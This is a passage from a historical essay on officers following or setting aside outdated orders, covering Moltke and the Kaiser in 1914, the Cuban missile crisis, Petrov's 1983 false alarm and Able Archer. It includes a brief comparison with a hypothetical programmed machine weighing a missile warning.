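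Generals dreaded even short delays, as the warnings Van Evera collects from the last week of July show. Joseph Joffre, the French chief of staff, told his cabinet that each day's delay in calling up reservists would cost France ten to twelve miles of territory. Helmuth von Moltke, the German chief of staff, wrote that "every hour of delay makes the situation worse". Van Evera thinks these fears rested on European officers' mistaken belief that attackers had the advantage. Machine guns and barbed wire had given it to defenders, and an army that could hold its ground with fewer men had less reason to panic about starting two days late.

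At least one general, the Prussian war minister Erich von Falkenhayn, seemed content at one point for Germany to start mobilizing two or three days after Russia and Austria-Hungary, since it would still finish first. At other times in the crisis he pressed for speed.

### Russia's two mobilizations

Russia's ministers first hoped to mobilize only the military districts facing Austria-Hungary, to warn Vienna without alarming Berlin. The army's planners objected that they had no proper timetable for this. Their schedules assumed a war against both Germany and Austria-Hungary, and some districts supplied men and trains for both fronts. If Germany joined in after a partial mobilization, the staff would have to start a general one with reservists already travelling and trains in the wrong places.

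Tsar Nicholas II signed an order for general mobilization on 29 July. That evening he withdrew it after receiving a conciliatory telegram from his cousin Wilhelm II, the German emperor. The general with the order was already at the central telegraph office in St Petersburg, waiting for the clerks to send it, when a call came to cancel it. Orders for partial mobilization went out instead. The change did no damage because none of the general mobilization telegrams had been sent.

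The next afternoon Sergei Sazonov, the foreign minister, persuaded the Tsar to order general mobilization after all. According to the foreign ministry's daily record, General Nikolai Ianushkevich, the chief of staff, had told Sazonov that once he had the order he would go away, smash his telephone and make sure nobody could find him to cancel the mobilization a second time.

Ianushkevich thought he knew better than the Tsar what Russia needed. He wanted the Tsar's signature to be final, so he proposed to cut himself off so that the Tsar could not reach him with a change of mind. A better telegraph would not have helped because, unlike the patrol captain with the dead radio, he meant to be out of contact.

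Stopping at partial mobilization probably would not have kept the peace. Van Evera records that on 29 July Germany warned Russia that it would respond to even a partial mobilization by mobilizing too. Sazonov also feared that Germany was preparing in secret, and he thought that Russia could do the same. Russia ordered general mobilization at 6 p.m. on 30 July, and red posters announcing it went up in the streets overnight. On 31 July the German ambassador astonished the Russian foreign ministry by arriving with one of them. Berlin had reliable confirmation by 11.45 that morning, and at 1 p.m. it ordered the preliminary stage of its own mobilization.

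### Liège and Luxembourg

Unlike the Russian and French armies, the German army could not mobilize and then wait for long behind its own frontier, because its planners had made an invasion part of the mobilization.

Germany expected to fight France and Russia together. Seven of its eight armies would go west, cross Belgium and defeat France in about six weeks, before Russia was ready, and then move east by rail. The route through Belgium narrowed at Liège, a fortified city on the Meuse where the main railways met. Moltke had written before the war that possession of Liège was "the sine qua non of our advance". He needed its bridges and tunnels intact, so his troops had to get there before the Belgians could dig in between the forts or blow up the lines. They would have to attack with peacetime units in the first days, while most of the army was still mobilizing.

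*August 3, 1914*, a page on the German army's opening operations, dates this plan for a surprise attack to 1911. Only the General Staff knew of it, and they took particular care to keep it from the Kaiser, whom they considered a gossip.

Germany planned to occupy Luxembourg even earlier, as soon as the Kaiser decreed mobilization, to take over its railways, according to Weapons and Warfare. The 16th Infantry Division, based around Trier, was to carry out the occupation. Mental Floss' *France Mobilizes, Germany Declares War on Russia* puts the first incursions only hours after mobilization began.

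The order that Wilhelm signed mentioned none of this. *The Kaiser's Order for German Mobilization (August 1, 1914)*, from German History in Documents and Images, translates the two-sentence text. It orders the army and navy to be "made ready for war in accordance with the mobilization plans" and sets 2 August as the first day. Someone who read only the order would expect men to report to depots. The invasion of two neutral countries was in the plans, and Wilhelm's own staff had hidden an essential part of them from him, so he did not know what he was ordering.

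### 1 August

Germany had given Russia until noon on Saturday 1 August to stop its mobilization, but no answer came. According to Yellin, a writer for the site Daily Kos, Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg waited until four in the afternoon, then gave in to Falkenhayn and arranged a meeting with the Kaiser. Wilhelm signed the mobilization order at the palace in Berlin at about five, and Moltke drove with it to the General Staff.

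Minutes later a telegram from London reached the palace. Prince Lichnowsky, the German ambassador, had sent it shortly after eleven that morning, following a message from Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary. As Lichnowsky understood him, Britain would stay neutral and guarantee French neutrality if Germany did not attack France. Germany would then have to fight only Russia. The Kaiser was delighted and called Moltke back.

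Wilhelm told Moltke to "march the whole of the army to the East", as Historydraft's *World War 1* words it. Moltke refused. He wrote that autumn that he had told the Kaiser nobody could improvise the deployment of an army of millions, which took a full year of hard work and could not be changed once settled. He had warned that the Kaiser would have a disorderly crowd of armed men without supplies if he insisted. Moltke also objected that the French would be free to attack from behind. Wilhelm answered that Moltke's uncle, the field marshal who had beaten France in 1870, would have given him a different reply.

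They compromised by agreeing that the army would deploy in the west as planned, and that large forces would move east afterwards if France stayed out. The chancellor telegraphed this to London early in the evening, promising that German troops would not cross the French frontier before 7 p.m. on Monday 3 August, to give Britain time to confirm its offer.

Bethmann Hollweg then raised Luxembourg, since an invasion that night would wreck any deal with France. Moltke protested that he needed the railways. Without consulting him further, the Kaiser told an aide to telephone and telegraph Trier that the 16th Division was not to march in. Moltke wrote that he felt as if his heart would break. When the department brought him written confirmation of the halt, he refused to sign it.

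Some of the division's men may already have crossed the border. Barbara Tuchman's popular history *The Guns of August* (1962) says that a company of the 69th Regiment seized the railway station at Troisvierges, just inside Luxembourg, at seven that evening. Half an hour later a second party drove up and told them there had been a mistake, and they left. Magistoria (2020), a history blog, says the regiment's advance troops entered only during the night of 1–2 August. The two accounts are compatible if the evening party was small and soon left, but the incident is less well established than the quarrel at the palace.

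If Tuchman's version is right, this company was the only unit that day to carry out an outdated order in the most straightforward sense. The soldiers occupied a station for half an hour, and nobody fired at them. Luxembourg had only a few hundred soldiers, and a messenger with a car corrected the mistake.

At about eleven the Kaiser received a telegram from King George V saying there must have been a misunderstanding. Britain had made no such offer. What Grey had in mind is still unclear. Some historians believe he had floated an arrangement under which the French and German armies would face each other without fighting, and then dropped it. Chicago Boyz (2018), a group blog, calls Lichnowsky's report a misinterpretation. The Kaiser, who had gone to bed, sent for Moltke and told him he could now do what he wanted. Moltke released the 16th Division, which travelled by bicycle, car and train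 and took Luxembourg's bridges and railways before morning. WWI Today records that on 2 August the Luxembourg government protested to Grey that this violated the neutrality guaranteed by the 1867 Treaty of London.

Moltke is the main source for what he said at the palace. He wrote after losing the Battle of the Marne and his post, when he had reason to present himself as having stood by the plan. But Falkenhayn and other officers in the room also left accounts, which agree in outline that the Kaiser tried to turn the army, Moltke told him it was impossible, and the Kaiser stopped the 16th Division anyway.

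### Whether Moltke should have obeyed

On the evening of Saturday, 1 August, literal obedience would have been safer. The Kaiser told Moltke in person exactly what he wanted, but Moltke wanted to keep to Friday's plan. An officer as "blindly obedient" as the robot in Milli and colleagues' model would have halted at Luxembourg without an argument. The officers at Trier behaved in this way, stopping after a telephone call in the early evening and starting again around midnight.

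Moltke believed that the Kaiser wanted above all not to lose the war, and that an army in railway sidings with the French behind it would lose. He would not have accepted that he was rigidly following an old plan. On this view, he was inferring what the Kaiser would want on reflection and protecting him from a foolish order. The same act can be both, but accounts of 1914 usually mention only the rigidity.

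The two orders Moltke resisted also differed greatly. Obeying the halt at Luxembourg delayed Germany by a few hours and took no lives. The Kaiser was wrong about Britain, but the army could still resume its advance the next morning.

Marching the whole army east on the strength of an unconfirmed telegram would have been a much bigger gamble. Germany would have been at war with Russia, and Russia's ally France, which had ordered mobilization that same afternoon, might well have attacked. But German troops would not have entered Belgium on 4 August, and the invasion of Belgium brought a divided British cabinet and public into the war. Obedience would not have produced peace, but it could have produced a smaller war, at least for some weeks.

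If Moltke had obeyed the Kaiser on the evening of 1 August, he would have had to reverse the change at eleven o'clock, when the King's telegram came. This would not have caused the chaos he predicted, because almost nothing was moving yet. Reservists were still at home, and most of the trains for the frontier were not due to leave for several days. The staff would have lost an evening's paperwork. Moltke spoke of altering a deployment in progress, but the Kaiser was asking him to choose a different one before it started.

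The Kaiser could not check what Moltke told him, because he had no railway staff of his own and nobody else at the palace could tell whether turning the army east was impossible or merely difficult. Moltke could have given him a choice by setting out the consequences of each option. He might have said, for example, that he could hold everyone at the frontier until Monday and send some armies east within two weeks, but could not guarantee their supplies. The Kaiser still found one step he could stop by himself, the entry into Luxembourg.

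### War by timetable

The historian A. J. P. Taylor gave the best-known account of these schedules. In 1963 he wrote that the war was "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables", and he later titled a book *War by Timetable*. In his version, no government wanted a general war, but each mobilized to deter the others or to avoid falling behind, and carrying out their plans brought the war about. Henry Kissinger similarly wrote of a political and military "doomsday machine".

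Levy (1986), in *Organizational Routines and the Causes of War*, turned Taylor's story into a general question for political scientists. Armies, like other large organizations, run on routines prepared in advance, and a leader in a crisis can often choose only among existing routines. According to Goertz and Levy, his later view was that political leaders in 1914 had choices but very little room for manoeuvre, so the chance of avoiding war was slim.

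Herwig (2011), in *Military Doomsday Machine*, calls the timetable argument "specious". In each capital, a group of perhaps five to ten people decided on war after weighing their options. Generals had been asking for war or mobilization for years without getting it. Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, the Austro-Hungarian chief of staff, had pushed for it so often that his foreign minister complained of his "war, war, war". Herwig argues that in July 1914 the generals' pleas again had no effect until the politicians had made up their minds.

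In *New Light on 1914* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), Marc Trachtenberg raises different doubts about Taylor's account. He finds it astonishing how little thought the continental governments gave to what a settlement might contain. Taylor's argument requires the mobilizations to have cut short a negotiation, but there was hardly one under way. Trachtenberg adds that it was the approach of war that pressed governments to compromise, so nobody could have conducted the diplomacy calmly and separately from the military preparations. He also thinks that Russia and France hid their early measures because they knew how dangerous those measures were.

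Dale Copeland, replying in the same forum, goes further than Trachtenberg on Germany. He argues that its leaders preferred a continental war to a limited punishment of Serbia because they expected Russia to grow too strong for them within a few years. If so, the order in which Russia and Germany mobilized hardly matters. Moltke's remarks give this some support. According to Van Evera, Moltke called war unavoidable in December 1912 and wanted it "the sooner the better", and he said much the same in May 1914. Like Warrington off Java, Moltke may simply have wanted the fight when he told the Kaiser that the railways left no choice.

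Herwig argues convincingly that timetables did not make Austria-Hungary attack Serbia or make the Kaiser promise to support it. But his claim that generals got their way only after politicians had decided fits the afternoon of 1 August better than the evening. By six o'clock the Kaiser, Germany's highest political authority, had changed his mind, and his chief general told him it was too late. The schedule mattered most once a leader had chosen war and then wanted to call off part of it.

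*The Strategy Bridge*'s essay on German planning offers a psychological explanation for this, drawing on the political scientists Dominic Johnson and Dominic Tierney. They argue that people who believe war is imminent stop weighing whether to fight, concentrate on how, and resist information that would complicate their plans. Moltke had spent Friday and most of Saturday trying to get the Kaiser's signature on the mobilization order. Less than an hour after he got it, he was shown a telegram suggesting that Germany might not have to fight France.

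A further objection to Taylor is that Europe survived earlier crises in which the powers also had mobilization schedules. *Why 1914 but Not Before?*, a 2021 article by Jack Levy and William Mulligan, compares the July crisis with its precursors. All the powers had schedules in 1912, when Austria-Hungary secretly mobilized troops in Galicia, on the Russian border, during the First Balkan War, but no great-power war followed. Goertz and Levy explain why a cause that is always present tends to be considered less important. If a smoker lights a match in a house with a gas leak and it explodes, people blame the leak, because the smoker lights matches every day.

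Germany's 1914 mobilization schedule left it fewer options than earlier ones had, which weakens the objection that railway schedules cannot explain the outbreak of war because they also existed in earlier crises that ended without one. The plan for a surprise attack on Liège dated only from 1911, and until 1913 the General Staff also kept an alternative plan for sending most of the army east. In the Balkan crisis of 1912, Germany could still, on paper, have fought Russia first. By July 1914, its only plan began with an invasion of Belgium.

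### How much of the rigidity was technical

The General Staff stopped revising its eastern deployment plan in April 1913, sixteen months before Lichnowsky's telegram. Planners were sure that France would fight beside Russia, and keeping a second set of timetables up to date took a great deal of work for a war they did not expect. Moltke probably told the Kaiser the truth when he said that a deployment took a year to prepare, but he had helped decide in 1913 to stop updating the eastern plan.

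Hermann von Staab, a general who had worked on the army's railway planning, later took Moltke's remark as an insult to the railway staff. In 1925 he published a book to show that they could have moved troops east. According to Tuchman's summary, he claimed that with notice on 1 August, they could have put four of the seven western armies in the east by 15 August and left three to hold the French. Staab was defending his old department, and he drew up his charts in peacetime with no enemy to interrupt them. Still, his plan would have moved fewer troops than the Kaiser ordered, and it suggests that a general who wanted to turn part of the army could have made a reasonable attempt.

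Austria-Hungary tried to redirect troops during mobilization, with poor results. Conrad sent an army south against Serbia, then decided that he needed it against Russia. His railway staff told him that they could not turn the trains round without causing chaos, so many of the troops travelled to the Serbian frontier, got off, and later boarded again for Galicia, where they arrived late. Hamilton, in *War Planning*, notes that Austria-Hungary broke off the Serbian campaign after frantic appeals from the German chief of staff, Moltke, who had refused to redirect his own army. Austria-Hungary lost a third of its forces in Galicia. Hamilton blames a hopelessly mismanaged offensive, so the railway problems cannot account for all of the disaster, but this is the best evidence that generals were right to fear changing plans once the trains had left.

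Hamilton warns against speaking of "the plan" because staffs constantly revised their schedules. France went to war with its seventeenth plan, Russia with a modified version of Schedule 19A, and some leaders improvised major changes at the last minute. These revisions are evidence against the idea that a fixed document trapped everyone in 1914. They also make Germany's narrowing of its options in 1913 look more like a decision, since its planners had a chance every year to restore the eastern plan.

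Even the western plan may have been outdated. Hamilton takes the usual view that Alfred von Schlieffen, Moltke's predecessor, designed it for a war on two fronts. The historian Terence Holmes, whose work *The Strategy Bridge* summarizes, argues that Schlieffen meant the all-out attack for a war against France alone, with at least 48½ corps, and that against two enemies he favoured waiting and counterattacking. Moltke attempted the sweep through Belgium with 34 corps while also facing Russia. If Holmes is right, the plan Moltke defended on 1 August had lost its original conditions years earlier, and the Kaiser's telegram, had it been accurate, would have removed another condition.

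Germany kept its planned attack on Liège secret. This mainly misled Germany's own leaders, who went through July thinking they had more time between mobilizing and fighting than they did. Some governments make their plans hard to stop so that opponents will believe their threats, but that cannot explain Germany's arrangements, because its opponents did not know about the attack.

Turning the German army east would probably have been hard in any case, but holding it still in the west was easier. The German government offered to do so when it promised not to cross the French frontier before Monday evening. Its troops entered Belgium on Tuesday morning, so the promise hardly disrupted the schedule. A week's pause would have been much more disruptive, because the Belgians would have used it to strengthen Liège and prepare the tunnels for demolition.

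Moltke needed to take Liège by surprise because he had decided not to invade the Netherlands. Schlieffen's route had crossed the southern tip of Dutch territory, which gave the armies more room. Moltke wanted the Netherlands neutral so that Germany could trade through its ports during a long war, and his armies therefore had to squeeze past Liège. Returning to Schlieffen's route would have given his government more time to negotiate, but it would also have meant invading a third neutral country.

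## Nuclear crises in which officers followed or set aside procedure

In October 1962 President John F. Kennedy had trouble with schedules he did not know about, whereas the Kaiser in 1914 had been unable to change a schedule that his generals called fixed.

On 14 October an American U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. On the 22nd Kennedy announced that the US Navy would stop ships carrying weapons to the island and demanded that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, remove the missiles. Khrushchev agreed on the 28th. Between those dates, both men tried to avoid anything the other might mistake for the start of a war, while thousands of people on each side kept following orders they had received before the crisis.

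### Tests and patrols during the crisis

Vandenberg Air Force Base in California tested long-range missiles by firing them over the Pacific. One Atlas missile there was ready for a test launch when American forces went on alert, according to the political scientist Scott Sagan, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010). Strategic Air Command, which controlled America's bombers and land-based missiles, took over the base's test silos. Inkstick's *How Vandenberg Became a One-Stop Shop for Peace Activists* describes crews fitting nuclear warheads to nine missiles and aiming them at the Soviet bloc and China. Early on 26 October the base carried out its test anyway, with an unarmed missile.

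The test order still stood, and nobody in Washington seems to have asked whether the launch should go ahead. Kennedy would almost certainly have postponed it if someone had raised the question, so the order was effectively outdated. The danger was that Soviet intelligence might have learned about the nine warheads and then heard that a missile had left the base. But the Soviet Union had no satellites in 1962 that could detect a launch as it happened, and there is no sign that its leaders noticed this one.

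The next day a U-2 from Alaska, on what the Air Force called a routine air-sampling flight, strayed into Soviet airspace. *A Chronology of Events* (Chang and Kornbluh, 1998) records that Soviet fighters took off to intercept it and an American fighter went to meet it. Alaskan Air Command's records suggest that the American fighters carried nuclear air-to-air missiles. The U-2 got out without anyone firing. Kennedy laughed when he heard and said "there is always some [son of a bitch] who doesn't get the word". Khrushchev complained in a letter the following day that his forces could easily have mistaken the plane for a bomber.

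Sagan's book *The Limits of Safety* (1993) uses incidents like these to compare two theories about dangerous technology. High reliability theory holds that an organisation can run such technology almost without accidents if its leaders put safety first, train people well and duplicate the critical parts. Normal accidents theory, developed by the sociologist Charles Perrow, holds that a system with many parts that interact in unforeseen ways, and little slack between steps, will eventually fail however careful its operators are. Sagan concluded that the record of American nuclear forces fits Perrow's theory better.

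Some of his best evidence concerns safety measures that themselves caused trouble. On the night of 25 October, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm linked to other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wiring fault made the alarm sound the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. Commanders had told the pilots that there would be no practice drills during the alert, which removed their best reason to doubt the signal, so they assumed that war had begun. They were already moving when an officer drove towards them, flashing his lights to stop them.

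Three days later, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile from Cuba that was about to hit Florida. They had been running a test tape that simulated such an attack, to make sure they would recognise a real one, when a satellite came over the horizon. The air defence headquarters had little time to do anything but wait, and nothing exploded.

### The sabotage teams in Cuba

Since late 1961 the CIA had been running Operation Mongoose, a programme of spying and sabotage meant to overthrow Cuba's leader, Fidel Castro. During the missile crisis, a raid on a copper mine at Matahambre went ahead although officials had postponed it (National Security Archive, 2019). Investigators later blamed missed signals and the pressure on the CIA to produce results.

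William Harvey, who led the CIA's part of Mongoose, said he had kept Edward Lansdale, the general in charge of the whole programme, informed about the Matahambre operation. Harvey's memo to the agency's director, *Chronology of the Matahambre Sabotage Operation* (1962), lists the dates on which he had told Lansdale that he was going to try again to sabotage the mine, including 17, 18 and 20 October, after the discovery of the missiles. He called Lansdale's claim to have heard nothing since early October "patently false". Harvey was defending his own conduct, but he cited diary entries and named other people who had been present. He also recalled that General Maxwell Taylor, who chaired the committee supervising Mongoose, had asked in passing what had become of the operation. Taylor was told that the CIA had to presume the saboteurs lost.

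If Harvey was right, several senior people knew about the raid but did not connect it with the crisis they were working on every day. The team could hardly have known what Washington was discussing.

According to the U.S. Senate (1975) investigation of CIA assassination plots, the supervising committee ordered a halt to all sabotage on 30 October. CIA's *Operation MONGOOSE* (1962), a memo written that December, dates the halt to 26 October. The CIA had planned to send ten six-man sabotage teams, and three had already left. Chang and Kornbluh write that one of these teams blew up a Cuban industrial plant on 8 November.

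The halt and the earlier departures are well documented. For the explosion, Chang and Kornbluh rely on a history by Raymond Garthoff, who worked on the crisis as a State Department analyst. He had unusually good access, but his account is the source for both the date and the damage.

Four days before the explosion, a Soviet negotiator had asked the United States to guarantee that it would not carry out subversive activity against Castro. Anyone who traced the explosion to the CIA could reasonably have concluded that Washington was negotiating in bad faith. Neither side raised the explosion in the talks, and most of Kennedy's advisers seem never to have heard of it.

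It is unclear whether anyone tried to recall the team, or whether it had a radio that could receive a recall. The supervising committee had foreseen the problem, acknowledging in its March 1962 minutes, which the U.S. Senate committee quotes, that agents inside Cuba "cannot be effectively controlled from the U.S." The supervising committee could have put an expiry date on each team's orders, or told the teams to attack only after a fresh signal. Either measure would have prevented some operations, since saboteurs in hiding can easily miss a message, but the committee was in any case reluctant to approve sabotage.

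Rafael Quintero, a Cuban exile working with the CIA, telephoned the office of Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, to ask whether a mission planned for the end of October had approval. Kennedy had not known that missions were continuing. He went to CIA headquarters, confronted Harvey's staff and got the remaining teams stopped. Quintero was able to check his orders because he had the office's telephone number and was willing to bypass his superiors.

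### Arkhipov on the conning tower

Four Soviet submarines sailed for Cuba on 1 October, each carrying one nuclear torpedo along with its ordinary ones. On the 27th, American ships and aircraft hunting one of the submarines, B-59, dropped practice depth charges, small explosives that the US Navy used to signal a submarine to surface. B-59's captain was Valentin Savitsky, and Vasily Arkhipov, chief of staff of the submarine brigade, was also on board.

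In the best-known version, which Arms Control Wonk repeats, three officers voted on whether to fire the nuclear torpedo and Arkhipov voted no. It became famous after a 2002 conference in Havana, where Thomas Blanton, director of the National Security Archive, told reporters that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world", according to *Papers* in the Lawrence Journal-World.

The National Security Archive (2022) has since published a different account, in which there was no vote. B-59's batteries were nearly empty, so it surfaced that night to recharge them. Savitsky climbed to the conning tower and found aircraft passing twenty or thirty metres overhead, with searchlights shining in his eyes and guns firing around the boat. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the brigade, said in 2012 that Savitsky thought the war had started. Savitsky called for an urgent dive and for the crew to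 prepare the nuclear torpedo. But a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway, so Savitsky could not get down. Arkhipov, who was on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called him back. Nobody passed the order to the officer in charge of the torpedo. B-59 signalled to the Americans to stop their provocations, and it slipped away the next day.

Ketov was not on B-59. Three men who were aboard also reported the torpedo order, including Vadim Orlov, the head of the radio intercept unit, but none of them saw what happened on the tower. Arkhipov did, and he described the lights and the shooting in his only known public statement, a talk in Moscow in 1997. He said that a commander in that position could have dived by instinct and believed himself at war, and that within a couple of minutes it became clear that the aircraft was firing past the boat.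 He did not mention his own part or confirm that Savitsky had ordered anyone to prepare the nuclear torpedo. His silence is weak evidence against the story, because the submarine commanders had tried for decades to keep the incident quiet and Arkhipov complained that the journalist who revealed it was defaming the navy.

The submariners also disagreed about what their orders allowed. Some remembered that a captain needed permission from Moscow to use the nuclear torpedo. Ketov remembered a staff officer telling the captains, before they sailed, that they could use it if an American attack holed the hull. Savitsky's order would have been premature under either version, since nobody had damaged his boat.

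Arkhipov therefore seems to have broken no rule. As a senior officer advising a captain, he corrected a mistake about what was happening without changing the captain's orders. He was also lucky that Savitsky was delayed on the stairway. Otherwise, Savitsky might have been below, with the hatch closed, before Arkhipov worked out what the lights meant.

### Petrov and the five missiles

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre for the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites, south of Moscow. Relations with the United States were very poor, and less than four weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board. Shortly after midnight, Petrov's screens showed a missile launch from the United States, and then four more.

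Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm, and later gave several reasons. He expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, and he could not see why anyone would start a nuclear war with five. Operators watching the satellite's images could not find the missiles. Ground radar showed nothing, though it would not have picked up missiles that far away for some minutes. He also distrusted the system, which he thought had gone into service too early. Investigators later found that the satellite's sensors had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile exhaust.

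Most of this comes from interviews that Petrov gave from the 1990s onwards. His former commander, General Yuri Votintsev, confirmed that there had been a false alarm and that Petrov had handled it, but Petrov is the only source for what he was thinking. His accounts varied, and in some he said he was no more than 50 percent sure that the alarm was false when he made the call.

Petrov's job was to assess what the satellites detected and tell his superiors whether it was real, and he did. He had no missiles to launch, though people often describe him as having disobeyed orders or refused to launch. If he departed from procedure, it was by reporting a false alarm with more certainty than he felt. The army reprimanded him for failing to fill in the log during the alarm, and he replied that he had been holding a telephone in one hand and an intercom in the other.

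It is also unclear whether Petrov would have started a war by reporting an attack. His superiors would have had a few minutes to wait for radar, which would have shown no missiles. But they might have been frightened, tired and inclined to believe the worst, which is why so many people are glad that he answered as he did.

### A machine at Petrov's desk

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons, opens *Army of None* (2018) with Petrov's story and asks what a machine would have done in his place. He answers that it would have done whatever it was programmed to do, without understanding the consequences. A machine programmed to report an attack when the satellite showed five launches would have reported an attack.

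The obvious reply is that they could have programmed it to doubt. Much of Petrov's reasoning can be written as a short calculation. Let *a* be the chance that the United States attacks on a given night, *s* the chance that such an attack would first appear as only five missiles, and *f* the chance that the satellites produce a false alarm of this kind on a given night. When five missiles appear, the probability that the attack is real is roughly

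*a* × *s* / (*a* × *s* + *f*)

If *a* is 1 in 10,000, *s* is 1 in 100 and *f* is 1 in 1,000, the probability of a real attack is about 1 in 1,000. A machine using these numbers would report a false alarm, as Petrov did. It could also wait for the radar, and the probability would fall further if the radar detected no missiles.

The result depends heavily on the numbers chosen, so the same formula can support either Petrov's doubts or a frightened officer's certainty. A programmer who thinks an attack much more likely in a tense autumn might set *a* at 1 in 100, and one who expects a small opening strike against command centres might set *s* at 1 in 2. With the same false alarm rate, the machine would calculate the probability of a real attack as about 83 per cent. If the radar would miss a real attack only one time in twenty, a blank radar screen would lower that to 20 per cent, which may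 still be high enough to alarm a general.

Scharre is right that the machine's answer depends on its programmers, but Petrov's answer also depended partly on the people who trained him, because they taught him to expect a massive attack. His own contribution was his distrust of the satellites. A program could have accounted for their unreliability only if the people who put them into service too early had specified how unreliable they were, and an engineer under pressure to declare a system ready has good reason to understate that figure.

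If Soviet computers had been programmed to disregard five missiles, the Americans might also have discovered the rule and begun an attack with five. They could not have counted on Petrov to dismiss such a warning, because he was not on duty every night, and he thought his colleagues, who were career soldiers, might have reported an attack. That unpredictability would worry anyone who wanted the warning centre to respond the same way to the same evidence.

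Like Arkhipov, Petrov had to work out what was happening. He did not have to guess what the Soviet government wanted, which was to be warned of a real attack without false alarms. An agent that understood its orders perfectly could still have misjudged the situation.

### Perroots and Able Archer

Six weeks later NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which headquarters practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots headed intelligence for the US Air Forces in Europe, at Ramstein in West Germany. He later described the exercise's setting as "relatively benign" in *End of Tour Report Addendum* (1989). During the exercise, he learned that Soviet air units were taking unusual precautions. The National Security Archive reports that signals intelligence showed the Soviet 4th Air Army making "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons".

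Perroots's commander asked him whether American forces should raise their own alert level. Perroots advised that they should keep watching instead, because the evidence did not justify a higher alert. The alert level stayed the same, and the exercise ended on 11 November.

No rule required Perroots to recommend matching an opponent's alert. Doing so was a normal precaution, but it was a matter of judgement, and his commander had asked for his advice. His account also gives little evidence that he had read Soviet intentions well. He did not know at the time how seriously some Soviet officials took the danger of an American surprise attack, and he later said he was unsure what he would have advised if he had known. His letter led the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, to investigate. It concluded that the officers had acted correctly but on instinct,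 since nobody had briefed them about Soviet fears.

How much danger Perroots averted is disputed. The National Security Archive's *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (2015) quotes the board's view that the United States might have put its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". A critic whose reply appears in Unredacted's *Able Archer 83 Less Frightening Than Many Have Claimed* (2017) finds the evidence for this poor. He argues that writers have confused Able Archer with the larger field exercises that preceded it each autumn. He adds that none of the Soviet measures cited against him has a firm date during the exercise, which ran from 2 to 11 November, and that Soviet nuclear forces held lower-level training all year.

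The critic's point about dates weakens the claim that the world nearly ended in November 1983, but it does less to weaken the case for Perroots's decision. If Soviet commanders were frightened, an American alert would have frightened them more, and if they were not, there was little need for one. His advice against an alert would have been wrong only if the Soviet Union had been about to attack.

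### Officers who raised the danger

Around noon on 27 October 1962, hours before B-59 surfaced, a Soviet missile crew in Cuba shot down a U-2 and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Soviet commanders in Cuba made the decision, but Kennedy's advisers assumed that the Kremlin had ordered it as a deliberate escalation. One general claimed responsibility in 1987, but other Soviet sources name two different officers, Stepan Grechko and Leonid Garbuz.

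By most later accounts, the overall Soviet commander in Cuba had reserved the decision to fire on the U-2 for himself, and his deputies fired because they could not reach him. They expected an American attack within a day or so, and the plane had photographed positions that American bombers would want to hit. The day before, Castro had ordered Cuban gunners to fire on any American aircraft, and he had refused the Soviet ambassador's request to rescind the order. The deputies inferred that their commander and Moscow would want the plane stopped. Chang and Kornbluh record that the Soviet defence minister gave the officers only a mild reprimand and ordered them not to attack any more U-2s.

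Kennedy also set aside an outdated order of his own. On Tuesday he and his advisers had decided that if a missile brought down a U-2, American aircraft would destroy the site that fired it. When a U-2 was shot down on Saturday, he called off the reprisal that afternoon, reportedly to disbelief in the Pentagon. Officers who carried out the original decision would have been obeying him and would probably have killed Soviet soldiers. The plan had seemed sensible when a shot from a missile site looked like a clear message from Moscow. Kennedy still believed that it was one, but he was now close to a settlement and had more to lose.

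The teams of agents Harvey sent into Cuba are also an example of orders that ran on too long. He testified that he sent them to support an American invasion if one happened. An assistant to the CIA's director said that Harvey had sought guidance from senior officials during the crisis. When he did not get enough, he prepared for a war that he thought his government might soon order, though it was trying to avoid one.

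General Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, went beyond his orders in a smaller way. On 24 October, on orders from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, his forces went to DEFCON 2, one step below readiness for imminent war, for the first time. Power then sent his commanders uncoded messages on his own authority, saying that their plans were well prepared and that the alert was going smoothly. He later wrote that it was important for the Soviets to know how ready his forces were.

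Power was following one reading of the president's policy, since Kennedy wanted Khrushchev to take American strength seriously. But Kennedy was choosing each signal to Moscow with great care. Power added one without asking, even though, according to the text in Sagan's book, he told commanders who were unsure what to do to call headquarters if they had time. The signal's effect is unknown. Soviet listeners may have taken it as a threat, as useful confirmation that the Americans were in control of their forces, or as something they had already worked out from the bombers in the air.

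### What near misses can show

People tell these stories because they ended well, so they are weak evidence that judgement works better than procedure. Three officers who used their judgement calmed matters, and those who made things worse did not start a war. If B-59 had fired its torpedo, any surviving historians would have little reason to admire an officer's freedom to improvise on a submarine.

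The record of nuclear attack warnings also contains only false alarms, and more archives cannot change that, because no country has ever launched a nuclear attack on the United States or the Soviet Union. Everyone who doubted a warning was right, and an officer who dismissed every warning without checking it would have been right too. Petrov's success therefore cannot show how well he could tell a real attack from a false alarm.

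In one case from conventional war, an officer dismissed a warning of a real attack. On the morning of 7 December 1941, two privates at a radar station on Oahu, in Hawaii, saw a large formation of aircraft approaching from the north. They telephoned Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, who was expecting a flight of American bombers from California and told them not to worry about it. The aircraft were Japanese and on their way to Pearl Harbor. Tyler reasoned much as Petrov did. The radar system was new and unproven, the expected bombers could explain the sighting, and he had no particular reason to expect an attack that morning.

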